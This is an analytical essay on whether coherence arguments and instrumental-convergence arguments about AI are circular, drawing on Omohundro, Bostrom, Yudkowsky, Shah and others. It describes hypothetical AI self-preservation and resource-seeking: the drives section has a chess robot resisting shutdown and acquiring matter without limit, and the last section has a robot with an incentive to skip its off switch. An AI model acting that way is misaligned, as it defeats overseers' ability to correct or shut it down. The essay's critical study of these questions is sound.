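# Circularity between instrumental convergence and resource-based coherence arguments

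## The two arguments and how they could depend on each other

Coherence arguments and instrumental convergence both concern how capable agents behave, whether those agents are people, firms or machines. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices violate expected utility theory will, in some series of choices, give up something it values for nothing. Writers on artificial intelligence have inferred from this that very capable systems will act as expected utility maximizers. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as resources or survival, serve a wide range of final goals. Stronger versions add that agents with very different goals will therefore pursue the same means. Coherence arguments require a good that the agent would rather not waste, and arguments for instrumental convergence often start by assuming an agent that maximizes expected utility. If each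 argument relies on the other for its starting point, the reasoning may be circular.

### Utility and the money pump

Decision theorists start from preferences, meaning what an agent would choose over what. A utility function puts a number on each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, the action's expected utility is the probability-weighted average over its possible outcomes:

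EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Expected-utility maximization means choosing the action with the highest such average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who faces a 60 percent chance of rain. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent who maximizes expected utility takes the umbrella. If the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The utilities must therefore represent more than a ranking. They are not sums of money either,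 since an extra dollar can matter less to a rich agent than to a poor one.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the standard method for getting such numbers, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. The method assigns utility 0 to some reward *a* and utility 1 to a better reward *b*. If the agent is indifferent between a third reward *c* and a gamble with a four-fifths chance of *a* and a one-fifth chance of *b*, then *c* has utility 1/5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for exactly those agents whose preferences meet a few conditions. One is completeness, which requires that the agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Another is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

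Suppose an agent breaks transitivity by preferring an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear than the quince, and the quince than the apple. Suppose also that the agent has an apple and ten dollars, and will pay a dollar to trade any fruit for one it prefers.

| Trade | Fruit held afterwards | Money left |
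|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | $10 |
| apple for quince | quince | $9 |
| quince for pear | pear | $8 |
| pear for apple | apple | $7 |

The agent wanted to make every trade, but it ends with the fruit it started with and three dollars less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a preference cycle like this one. The agent's trading was a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have left it better off by its own preferences, whatever happened. Here, it could have kept its apple and its ten dollars. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) gives a similar example in which someone pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps that lead back to mushroom.

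Without the payments, the agent would still trade from apple to quince to pear and back to apple, but it would end where it began, with no identifiable loss. The money pump argument against cyclic preferences therefore depends on the resource premise, the assumption that there is a tradeable good of which the agent prefers more to less, other things equal. Yudkowsky states this premise in a footnote. He suggests that readers who doubt that the penny matters think of it as time. The agent can't recover the minutes it spends moving pizza slices around, and an effective agent could sometimes have used them to get something else it wanted.

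### Two agents that escape

An agent with the same cyclic taste in fruit but no interest in money would make the same three trades and end with an apple and seven dollars. By its own preferences, that is no worse than an apple and ten dollars, so it has not followed a dominated strategy, even though its taste in fruit is still cyclic and no utility function over fruit fits it.

To escape the pump through this kind of indifference, the agent must have no other use for the money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) points out that if money buys all three fruits, and the agent prefers any fruit to none, then losing dollars means losing fruit, even if the agent doesn't care about money for its own sake. Similarly, one of Yudkowsky's characters, a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved, still has good reason to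 guard the budget, since each dollar lost could have gone to a patient.

A second agent likes money but also enjoys trading. Other things equal, it would rather have ten dollars than seven, but it would rather go once round the circle and finish with seven dollars than not trade and keep ten. It spends three dollars on the trading, as someone might on a cinema ticket, so calling the money a sure loss ignores what the agent got for it. AI Impacts mentions a similar agent that looks back over the trades and infers that losing the money must have been good, because the loss amounts to a set of exchanges that were each good.

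The resource premise is false of the agent that is indifferent to money. It is true of the happy trader, but the pump still fails because other things are not equal. Trading and sitting still differ in something else the trader cares about. The fruit example therefore assumes both that the agent wants the dollars and that it cares only about what it holds at the end.

Preferences of that last kind are outcome-directed, meaning they concern the states of the world that actions bring about, such as which fruit and how much money the agent has. History-based preferences concern complete sequences of actions and observations, including how the agent reached its current state. The trader's preferences are history-based, and they are coherent when described that way. The trader maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history with three swaps and 0 to every other history.

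Even in everyday cases, it can be unclear which description is right. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle if he has only three options. But for Maurice, staying home after refusing the mountains may be a different option from staying home after refusing Rome, in which case there are more than three options and no cycle.

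In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows that any policy maximizes some utility function. Take any policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and any other policy collects less, so the agent maximizes utility. This works even for a robot that only twitches. We therefore can't infer anything about an agent's behavior from the fact that it maximizes some utility function, unless we limit what the function can depend on.

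### Both arguments as numbered premises

Authors seldom set out either argument premise by premise. In that form the coherence argument runs:

- **C1.** There is a tradeable good of which the agent prefers more to less, other things equal.
- **C2.** An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility will, in some run of choices, waste that good. It ends with less than it could have had, and with nothing to show for the difference.
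- **C3.** Sufficiently capable agents do not waste the good in this way.
- **C4.** So sufficiently capable agents act as expected-utility maximizers.

C1 is the resource premise. C2 is the mathematical part. The fruit table is a small example of it, and fuller versions cover choices under uncertainty as well as plain rankings. C3 is a prediction about agents. Shah reports one reason for it, which is that if people could notice a much smarter agent's failures of coherence, the agent could notice them too. The words "act as" in C4 limit the conclusion to outward behavior, leaving open whether the agent computes with utilities internally.

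Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known informal arguments for instrumental convergence, in 2008 and 2012. A version closer to the later, formal work runs:

- **I1.** Sufficiently capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes.
- **I2.** For most utility functions over outcomes, more resources raise the expected utility that the agent can attain.
- **I3.** So most sufficiently capable agents seek resources.

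The fruit example shows why I2 is plausible. Suppose one dollar buys only a quince, while two dollars buy any one of the three fruits. There are six ways to rank three fruits without ties. In four of them, the apple or the pear comes first, and an agent with that ranking does better with two dollars. In the other two, the quince comes first, and the second dollar makes no difference. Someone who has no idea which ranking the agent has can still expect it to want the second dollar. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes "most" precise in a similar way. To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over another.

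I1 is easy to overlook because informal statements often omit it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's definition. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. I2 is a version of Goal Realization, and I3 is a version of Goal Pursuit. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize them, often in something like the sense of expected-utility maximization. I1 makes that assumption explicit.

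He also worries about the step for a different reason. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A person who would never rob a bank can still satisfy C1, which only compares more money with less when nothing else is at stake. But I3 becomes doubtful if "seek resources" means seeking them even when that does great harm to other things the agent values.

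The possible loop is now easy to mark:

| Conclusion | Premise it could supply | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| C4: capable agents act as expected-utility maximizers | I1: capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes | the utility function must be about outcomes |
| I3: most capable agents seek resources | C1: the agent prefers more of some tradeable good | the agent must be one of the "most", and the resource must be tradeable |

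Tarsney describes the step from C4 to I1 but does not take it. He assumes an expected-utility maximizer and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". In a footnote he mentions one possible justification, that other agents are open to sure losses, which optimization processes would penalize and so eliminate. He is skeptical of that reasoning, so his results rest on an unproved assumption and his argument is not circular. Some defenders of coherence arguments do take the step from I3 to C1, citing instrumental convergence as the reason to expect that a suitable resource exists. An author can take one of these steps and reject the other, so the combined literature can contain a circle even if no single author's argument does.

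### Repetition, weaker premises and mutual evidence

One argument holds that capable agents would maximize expected utility over outcomes because they would otherwise waste resources. This assumes that they would mind wasting resources. If the only reason to think so is that they maximize expected utility over outcomes, and most such maximizers want resources, then the argument assumes its conclusion, which is called begging the question. Even if every step is valid, the argument gives someone who doubted the conclusion no reason to accept it.

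Some reasoning looks circular in this way but is harmless. Von Neumann's method for measuring utility assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, even though the method is supposed to define utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends this as ordinary measurement, which always relies on some assumption about how the hidden quantity relates to what one can observe. The agent's choices can also show that the assumption is false, which they could not do if the method simply repeated it. For example, an agent might rank *c* between *a* and *b* and yet prefer *c* to every gamble between *a* and *b*, in which case the method finds no utility function.

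A premise may also need only a weaker form of the conclusion. C1 requires only one good that this agent would rather keep. It does not require that most agents seek resources, that this agent weigh probabilities consistently, or that it have a preference between every pair of options. The fruit buyer meets C1 because it prefers any fruit to none and because money buys fruit, and an observer could establish both facts without knowing whether the buyer maximizes expected utility. Deriving a stronger claim from a modest one is not circular, but the modest claim needs separate grounds and must be strong enough for C2 to apply. AI Impacts sets a similar condition when it expects some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, in systems that start out with at least a little goal-directedness. If only full expected-utility maximizers have wants stable enough to satisfy C1, the argument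 would be circular.

Two claims can also support each other as evidence. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace objects to treating the whole dispute as one about logical implication. She argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, if it makes some behaviors more probable than others. Similarly, each of the two conclusions here can make the other more probable without implying it. Suppose an observer gives a 40 percent chance that capable agents both maximize expected utility over outcomes and want resources, a 40 percent chance that they do neither, and a 10 percent chance to each of the mixed cases. Each claim then has a probability of 50 percent. If the observer learns that capable agents are maximizers, the probability that they want resources rises to 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 percent. Learning that they want resources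 raises the probability that they are maximizers by the same amount. This mutual support is not a fallacy, but the observer has to learn one of the claims from another source, such as a study of how agents behave. Citing each claim in favor of the other, with no further evidence, leaves both at 50 percent.

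## Omohundro and Bostrom, 2007 to 2012: resources as premise and as conclusion

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave both arguments in a single talk in September 2007, which he later posted as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. Both rely on the claim that more resources serve almost any goal. He used it first to argue that AI systems will come to maximize expected utility, and then to argue that such systems will seek resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about resources without first arguing that AI systems will come to maximize expected utility.

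### Vulnerabilities in place of axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued from axioms about what a rational agent prefers. In 1954 Leonard Savage did the same, extending their theory to agents that must supply their own probabilities. Omohundro thought starting from axioms was a poor way to predict machines, because it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated origin will obey them. He found it more convincing to argue that a system that breaks the axioms will end up worse off.

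Omohundro measures losses in four physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Every computation and every physical action uses some of them. A vulnerability is something that uses up an agent's resources "with no benefit from your perspective." An observer can check whether the resources are gone, but has to know what the agent wants to tell whether it benefited.

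In Omohundro's main example, someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Starting in Palo Alto with ten gallons of fuel, this person drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, preferring each destination to the place they just left. Each leg uses one gallon, so they end where they started with seven gallons. The pattern is the same as in the fruit trades, but nobody sells the driver anything. The driving itself uses up the fuel, so the example works even for an agent that is alone and has no concept of money.

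Circular preferences are the simplest of Omohundro's three cases, because the driver knows where each road leads. The second case is a choice with known probabilities, such as a bet on a roulette wheel. The third is a choice such as a bet on a horse race, where bettors must estimate the probabilities themselves. Here the vulnerabilities are what he calls Dutch bets, sets of bets that the agent accepts willingly and that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bettor gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60 percent chance of winning. A ticket that pays $10 if the first horse wins then looks worth $6, and so does the same ticket on the second. The bettor pays $12 for both tickets and collects $10 whichever horse wins.

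Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he uses this term for an agent that maximizes expected utility, taking its probabilities from its own beliefs and updating them by Bayes' theorem as it observes outcomes. He refers his audience to the appendix of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) for the mathematics.

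The theorem assumes completeness, meaning that all possible outcomes must be comparable. Omohundro acknowledges this in a talk he posted alongside *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and considers it reasonable because the system might have to choose between any two outcomes. However, an agent can choose one of two options without ranking them, as a person might when picking between two careers. Whether such an agent must waste resources became a separate dispute about a decade later.

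### One claim, used twice

Omohundro did not number his premises. In the terms of the two arguments above, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- **O1.** The system has some goal and acts to achieve it.
- **O2.** For almost any goal, a system with more space, time, matter and free energy can achieve it better.
- **O3.** So a system that burns up these resources for nothing usually does worse by its own standard.
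- **O4.** A system that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will, in some possible situation, burn up resources for nothing.
- **O5.** A system that can change itself will look for such flaws and remove them.
- **O6.** So self-improving systems come to act as expected-utility maximizers.
- **O7.** An expected-utility maximizer takes whatever action raises its expected utility most, and by O2, gaining and keeping resources will usually raise it.
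- **O8.** So most self-improving systems seek resources.

Omohundro states O2, the claim that resources are useful, twice in the Summit talk. Just after listing the four resources, and before stating the theorem, he remarks that having more of them helps with nearly every goal. After the theorem, he calls rational systems devices for converting resources into expected utility and adds that with more resources they can do more of whatever they want. O8 is a different claim, that systems will seek resources. Omohundro never cites O8 or the theorem in support of O2, so the argument uses one premise twice and does not assume its conclusion.

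That defense would fail if O2 were true only of expected-utility maximizers. To check whether it is, let S(r) be the set of outcomes that a system can bring about with resources r. If the system can leave extra resources unused, then for any larger r′, everything in S(r) is also in S(r′), so the best outcome in S(r′) is at least as good as the best in S(r). A chess robot with enough power for fifteen games, for example, can still stop after ten. This argument requires no probabilities or utilities, only a ranking of outcomes with a best one. Omohundro makes the same observation about software in the Stanford talk, where he plots a program's running time against the space it may occupy. The curve never rises, because a program allowed more space doesn't have to use it.

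This shows only that extra resources do no harm. They help only if the system could achieve its goal more fully with more of them. Omohundro thinks almost all goals are like this because everything a system might do, whether computing or building, takes some of the four resources. There are exceptions, and he suggests creating some on purpose by giving systems goals that include limits on resource use.

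O2 does require the goal that resources serve to be free of cycles. If the driver cared only about the three cities, a full tank would put all three within reach, but none would be best, so it would be meaningless to say that more fuel lets the driver achieve the goal better. This requirement is much weaker than expected-utility maximization, since a robot that simply wants to win more games meets it, even if its bets on horses are inconsistent.

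A different difficulty comes from the way Omohundro describes the systems he starts with. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Suppose that the goal is either met or not met, with utility 1 if it is met and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an action is then

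EU(A) = P_A(goal) · 1 + (1 − P_A(goal)) · 0 = P_A(goal)

A system that always takes the action most likely to achieve its goal already maximizes expected utility. If O1 means this, the theorem adds nothing for such a system, and O6 repeats the starting assumption. The circularity then comes from the definition of intelligence and does not involve resources.

Omohundro probably means something looser. He applies the argument to neural networks, genetic algorithms and theorem provers, and he expects early systems to have goals buried in their code in complicated ways. He introduces utility functions when goals conflict, as when the chess robot must also play checkers and decide how much of one game to give up for the other. Such a system can pursue its goals, often successfully, before it has a consistent way to trade them off. On this reading, the theorem is a claim about how the system will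 eventually make those trade-offs.

### What the theorem adds to the drives

Omohundro derives four drives from O7: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. "Drives" is his word for tendencies that a system will have unless something in its goals counteracts them. His running example is a machine built only to win chess games. It resists being switched off because a future in which it is off contains no wins. It also wants a spaceship, because most matter and energy are in space. The creativity drive leads it to look for new ways of turning resources into utility, and Omohundro hopes that something like music or poetry could come of this.

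Omohundro's argument for the acquisition drive hardly needs the theorem. In the AGI-08 talk, he argues only that systems will want space, time, free energy and matter because having more of them helps with almost all goals. This combines O2 with the assumption that systems do what serves their goals. A robot that simply ranks more wins above fewer would take a free battery just because it would help the robot win more.

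Expected utility adds an account of how much the robot would give up or risk. Suppose it has enough energy for ten games and can stake all of it on a gamble with equal chances of leaving it enough for thirty games or none. If its utility is the number of games it plays, the gamble has an expected utility of 15, compared with 10 for keeping its energy, so it accepts. If it cares only about playing the next game, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 1, so it declines. In the second case, O2 gives the robot no use for more energy than one game takes, but a robot of either kind would object to losing all its energy for nothing. Predictions that AI systems will take large risks or do great harm for the sake of resources therefore depend much more on the utility function than does the claim that they would rather not waste resources.

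Efficiency depends on it more directly. In the Stanford talk, a system has to divide a fixed amount of space S between two programs so that they finish as quickly as possible in total. If T₁ and T₂ are their running times and the first program gets space s, the total is T₁(s) + T₂(S − s), which is lowest where

T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s)

A system has divided space between two programs in the best way when a little more space would speed up either program by the same amount. Otherwise it could gain by moving space from one to the other. Omohundro generalizes this into a resource balance principle that covers hearts and lungs, memories, and the departments of a firm. For the two programs, both gains are measured in seconds of running time per unit of space. But a heart and a set of lungs, or a chess module and a checkers module, produce different things, so the system needs a common scale for comparing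 their outputs. A utility function provides that scale, and the drive to protect the utility function from tampering also presupposes that the system has one.

### Why a system would repair itself

O5 is the step from a loss of resources to a prediction, and Omohundro's versions of it differ in how much they assume. The version in the talk posted with *The Basic AI Drives* starts from any goal-driven system and does not depend on expected utility. A system that improves itself gets better at reaching its goals for the rest of its existence, so self-improvement is among the most useful things it can do.

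At the start of the Summit talk, though, Omohundro says that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, which is why he thinks the argument applies to all AI. He then argues that self-improvement makes systems rational. If "rational" has its economic sense in both places, then only systems that are already rational are guaranteed to start improving themselves.

The later post *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is even closer to circular. It begins with the claim that most goals require resources, and derives the drives from what a system would do to maximize expected utility. Self-improvement is now one of the drives. Omohundro argues that systems redesign themselves to use their resources better to serve their expected utility, and that they become more and more rational because any irrationality is a chance to improve. But strictly speaking, a system that does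 not yet maximize expected utility has no expected utility to serve. Replacing "expected utility" with "goals" fixes this problem and returns the argument to its 2007 version. The argument then needs an account of how a system with inconsistent preferences could recognize that it is losing something.

### Seeing a loss as a loss

The driver who returns to Palo Alto has wasted three gallons only if the driver prefers being there with ten gallons to being there with seven. But the driver also prefers each stage of the trip to the one before. These four preferences form a cycle, and saying that the trip has "no benefit from your perspective" uses one of them, the preference for more gas, to judge the other three. The driver could remove the inconsistency just as well by deciding that the round trip is worth three gallons.

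One reason to give the fuel priority is hinted at in the AGI-08 talk, where Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational on their own. His own example can be built that way. Suppose that three parts of a system decide by majority vote where to drive, and rank the cities like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
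|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Berkeley | San Francisco | Palo Alto |
| Part 2 | San Francisco | Palo Alto | Berkeley |
| Part 3 | Palo Alto | Berkeley | San Francisco |

Parts 1 and 2 vote to leave Palo Alto for San Francisco, parts 1 and 3 vote to go on to Berkeley, and parts 2 and 3 vote to return to Palo Alto. The system therefore has circular preferences even though none of its parts do. Suppose each part would spend a gallon to reach a city it ranks higher, but otherwise wants to save fuel. At the end of the trip, all three would rather be in Palo Alto with ten gallons. The system can recognize this loss before it has settled which city it likes best, because all three parts value fuel.

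This is the kind of weaker premise that keeps the coherence argument from being circular. The system as a whole need not maximize anything, but its parts must have orderly wants and agree about the resource, and neither is guaranteed. If part 3 enjoyed driving for its own sake, the vote against the round trip would no longer be unanimous. The example also covers only rankings of outcomes that are certain, so it gives no reason to expect the parts to handle probabilities consistently.

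Omohundro's other example, from the Summit talk, is a male bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and attacked it. The bird kept this up for hours and came back every day for a month. Omohundro describes this as a vulnerability in the bird's preferences. But he judges the behavior by biological fitness, noting that the bird was not living any better or producing more offspring. As far as anyone can tell, the bird believed there was a rival in its territory and that driving it away was worth the effort. An agent with consistent preferences and a false belief about mirrors could behave the same way.

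The bird example better supports Omohundro's next point, a contrast between evolution and self-improvement. If cars with such bumpers had been common throughout the species' history, males that ignored them would have left more offspring than males that fought them. Evolution removes such wasteful behavior without any bird noticing the waste. But it does so only in situations that occur, which is Omohundro's explanation for why people reason well about familiar problems and badly about new ones. In the AGI-08 talk, he adds that markets have the same limit, because competitors can put pressure only on weaknesses they are already exploiting. By contrast, a self-improving system would examine its own design and repair weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

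Selection works if resource losses reduce survival or reproduction, even for a bird that is indifferent to both. Deliberate repair also works in situations that have never come up, but only if the system itself counts the loss of resources as a loss. Omohundro relies on deliberate repair to predict that AI systems will come closer than humans to the economic ideal, so his argument is strongest where it assumes more about what the system already wants.

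### Bostrom's final goals

Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering work but dislikes the word "drive," which suggests a psychological tug, so he speaks of instrumental values instead. He notes that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing is useful for many of their goals. His thesis is that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis does not mention utility functions, and Bostrom does not use a coherence theorem to argue for it.

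Bostrom's argument does make assumptions about rationality. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognize the reasons it has and act on them. He distinguishes this from richer senses of rationality using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this is irrational, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

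An agent can have that skill without maximizing expected utility. It needs goals that persist long enough to plan for, some idea of what would promote them, and a tendency to act accordingly. Bostrom can therefore replace I1, the premise that capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes, with the weaker premise that capable agents are good at pursuing their final goals. If his argument succeeds with that premise, convergence does not depend on coherence theorems, and a defender of coherence arguments could cite convergence to support C1 without circularity. Thorstad later singled out the inference from what would help agents to what they will do.

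Bostrom's case for resources depends more on technology than on decision theory. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computing power, backup copies or defenses. Expansion would take few resources with self-replicating space probes, since one successful launch could start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet or defenses that protect it. Bostrom also says that an agent without the technology may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and that an agent that arrives late may find that its rivals already hold everything within reach.

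In a footnote, Bostrom argues that even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might acquire resources without limit if it maximizes expected utility. After making the paperclips, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Suppose it is 90 percent sure at first, and each round of checking and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Its confidence rises to 99 percent, then 99.9, then 99.99. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and the agent has no better use for its time, it never stops. An agent content with 99 percent confidence would stop after one round. Having a goal is enough to make an agent want some resources, but an agent with a goal this small wants unlimited resources only if it keeps maximizing.

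Bostrom is also more doubtful than Omohundro that the usefulness of resources gives agents a reason to become coherent. He accepts that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability may accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no clever bookies, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing them. He concludes that there is no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency.

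A system that stores its preferences as a utility function cannot have circular ones, and Omohundro says in the talk posted with *The Basic AI Drives* that his paper shows this repair takes few resources. He grants in the AGI-08 talk that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so does not take too many resources. For example, if a flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of wasting 1,000 units of energy, removing it saves one unit on average, so a system that would have to use five units on the repair does better to keep the flaw.

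Omohundro and Bostrom both describe a case in which an agent could save resources by having fewer preferences. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage and covers situations that will almost certainly never arise, the agent has a reason to delete that part, which would leave it with no stored ranking of those outcomes. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter much. But an agent that deletes a ranking to save space is acting on the same motive to avoid waste that, in his main argument, is supposed to give it a complete ranking.

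## Yudkowsky's money examples and Shah's objection, 2017 to 2021

Unlike Bostrom, who made his case for convergence without coherence theorems, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on them heavily. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he argues that an agent that never wastes what it wants must look from the outside like an expected-utility maximizer. Nearly all of his examples involve money or fruit. In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that we can't predict any behavior from this conclusion without assuming something about what the agent wants.

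### A price for a life

Yudkowsky's main example comes from a psychology experiment of 2000. Subjects read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Most of them got angry at Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky replies that the other needs include saving other people. He gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

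| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses in hygiene when inserting central lines | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Buy a liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert buys the liver and turns down ten dialysis machines. For the same million dollars he could have saved 30 lives instead of one. In general, if he accepts an option that costs p dollars per life and refuses one that costs only q, then moving x dollars from the first to the second saves

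x/q − x/p

more lives, which is a gain whenever q is less than p. If no such move is available, every option he takes must be at least as cheap per life as every option he refuses, so some price separates them. An observer can then describe Robert as someone who pays up to, say, $500,000 for a life. Robert may never think of such a number. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

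This works only if each option costs little compared with the budget. Robert has to pass up a program that would save 100,000 lives at just $2,000 each because he doesn't have the $200 million it costs. Likewise, with $4 million left, he might save eight lives at $500,000 each because he can't afford to save 15 for $5 million.

Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, not about money. Because Robert wants to save lives and money saves them, he satisfies C1, the premise that the agent prefers more of some tradeable good to less. Neither fact is about what most agents want, so the example doesn't rely on instrumental convergence and is not circular. Yudkowsky's footnote about the pizza penny comes closer to relying on convergence, because it treats time as useful to effective agents in general, but it also starts with an agent that already has preferences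 and acts on them.

The stipulation also rules out preferences about how the money is spent. Suppose Robert wants this million to be spent on Johnny more than he wants to save 29 additional strangers. He would buy the same liver and turn down the same ten machines, but by his own standard he would have wasted nothing. An observer who sees only his purchases can't tell whether he has this preference or is wasting money.

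### Alice's apples and the two pennies

Yudkowsky then drops the assumption that Robert counts all lives equally. If Robert values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, he will move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children, although that saves six fewer lives. Robert no longer has a single total he should maximize, so Yudkowsky needs another way to identify waste.

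He finds it in a simpler example. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. That leaves her with five apples and one orange. She gave four apples for each orange and got back only two apples for one and three for the other. To see that she would have done better by not trading, an observer needs to know that she would rather have eight apples than five, but not how she values apples against oranges. For the general version, with many kinds of fruit, Yudkowsky assumes that she prefers more to less of every kind, other things equal.

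Consistent exchange rates are still not expected utility, which also requires the agent to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. To show how wasting money bears on this, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires

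U($1M) > 0.9 · U($5M)

and the second requires

0.45 · U($5M) > 0.5 · U($1M)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 · U($5M) > U($1M), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both preferences.

Yudkowsky shows how the contradiction can lose a person money. A switch is set to A, a certain $1 million, and can be moved to B, a 90 percent chance of $5 million. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets to play at all. Before the toss, A gives a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B a 45 percent chance of $5 million. The person prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch. If the toss allows the person to play, they face the original choice, prefer the certain million, and pay another penny to move the switch back, so they have spent two cents to leave it where it started. If not, they get nothing and have lost the first penny.

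Yudkowsky also considers someone who defends these choices by saying that they value the feeling of certainty. He accepts that this "may just be a fact about what you value," though he thinks it falls outside the formalism. He asks whether a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a chance at $5 million. This is a good question for anyone who cares mainly about what the money would do for the rest of their life, but an agent that cares mainly about the feeling got what it wanted for only two cents. Shah extends this defense to every possible pattern of behavior.

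### A utility function for any behavior

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* distinguishes two reasons to expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals. Intelligence alone might guarantee it, or people might be especially likely to build such systems. He disputes only the first, using the construction that gives an agent a utility of 1 whenever it follows its policy and 0 otherwise.

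Consider a robot that has two turns, and on each turn can either twitch or pick up a free battery. The twitcher's policy is always to twitch, and the collector's is always to pick up the battery. Shah's construction gives them these utilities:

| What the robot does | Twitcher's utility | Collector's utility |
|---|---|---|
| twitch, twitch | 2 | 0 |
| twitch, battery | 1 | 1 |
| battery, twitch | 1 | 1 |
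| battery, battery | 0 | 2 |

Each robot gets the highest utility available to it. Each has a complete and transitive ranking of the possible histories, and neither gives up anything it wants. So someone who knows only that a robot maximizes some utility function can't predict whether it will take the battery. The same method gives Alice a utility function under which her three trades are the best thing she could have done.

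The construction needs a small repair if the agent can end the run early. Suppose a robot could run for ten turns, but its policy is to switch itself off on the third. Following the policy earns 1 point per turn, for a total of 3. If the robot skips the off switch, it loses the point for that turn but can follow the policy on the remaining seven and finish with 9. A utility function meant to describe a robot that shuts itself down would thus score staying on higher. The repair is to give the robot nothing after its first departure from the policy, so that skipping the off switch earns 2 and using it earns 3. Without the repair, the incentive to survive comes from adding up rewards over time, not from consistency.

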